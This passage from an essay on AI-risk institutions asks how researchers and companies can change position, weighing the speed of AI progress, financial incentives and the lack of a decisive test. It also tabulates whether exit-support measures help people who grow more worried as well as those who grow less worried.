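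AI also moves much faster. John Colquhoun took three or four years to turn against fluoridation, and the recombinant DNA guidelines went unchanged for two and a half. Christiano thinks AI could take over AI research in less time than that. An institution that reviews its position every two years might be too late, so scheduling reviews around major new models would make more sense. One advantage of the speed is that forecasts can be checked sooner.

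Financial interests are a harder obstacle to overcome. DuPont could give up one group of chemicals and sell substitutes, but Anthropic and OpenAI have no other large business. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that their chief executives have nevertheless called for a slowdown. Grayson quotes Coxon as calling such statements "lip service" meant to keep employees from leaving. One way to test whether these calls are sincere would be to ask for the details that DuPont's promise lacked. A sincere chief executive could say which measurement would make the company slow down, who would take it, and by how much the company would slow.

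The most serious difference is that no agreed test can settle the largest claims about AI risk. Biologists could test recombinant bacteria behind containment, because an accident with one strain would probably have been limited. Tests on today's AI models are useful, but people disagree about whether we can infer much from their good behavior about models that are far more capable. The only decisive test would be to build such a model, which is what one side wants to prevent. Off-ramps can therefore help people change position on narrower questions, such as how fast AI is improving or whether a training method works, but they can't supply the missing evidence on the largest one.

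### Is this just a way of recruiting?

Someone who wants faster AI development could reasonably suspect that proposals to make it easier to leave AI companies are really meant to get their staff to quit. One way to check is to ask whether each measure would also help someone moving in the opposite direction.

| Measure | Helps someone who becomes more worried | Helps someone who becomes less worried |
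|---|---|---|
| Shares that arrive monthly | Yes, if they leave a company | Hardly, since safety nonprofits don't pay in shares |
| A ban on agreements not to criticise a former employer | Yes | Yes, if it also covers nonprofits and funders |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Rarely, since it covers reports of danger |
| Outside review of dismissals | Yes | Yes, if safety groups accept it too |
| Dated forecasts and bets | Yes | Yes, if either result counts |
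| A joint report that records disagreement | Yes | Yes, if it records doubts about the risks as carefully |
| Bengio's call to leave | Yes | No |

Bengio's letter fails the test, but he doesn't claim that it passes. It is an argument for one side, and people should judge it as one. Whistleblower protection also favors one side, but there is a separate case for it because the public has an interest in hearing about dangers, whatever it decides to do about them.

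Support is most lacking for people who become less worried about AI risk. A researcher at a safety nonprofit who decides that the danger is small may lose a grant, a professional network and many friends, or face accusations like those against Barnett, and there is no law or campaign to help. Funders who want honest research could promise to continue a grant to its end even if the researcher's conclusions change, and could pay for a few months of work afterwards. This would cost them little, and it would make their other grantees' warnings more believable, because people would know that those researchers could have reached a different conclusion without losing their grants.
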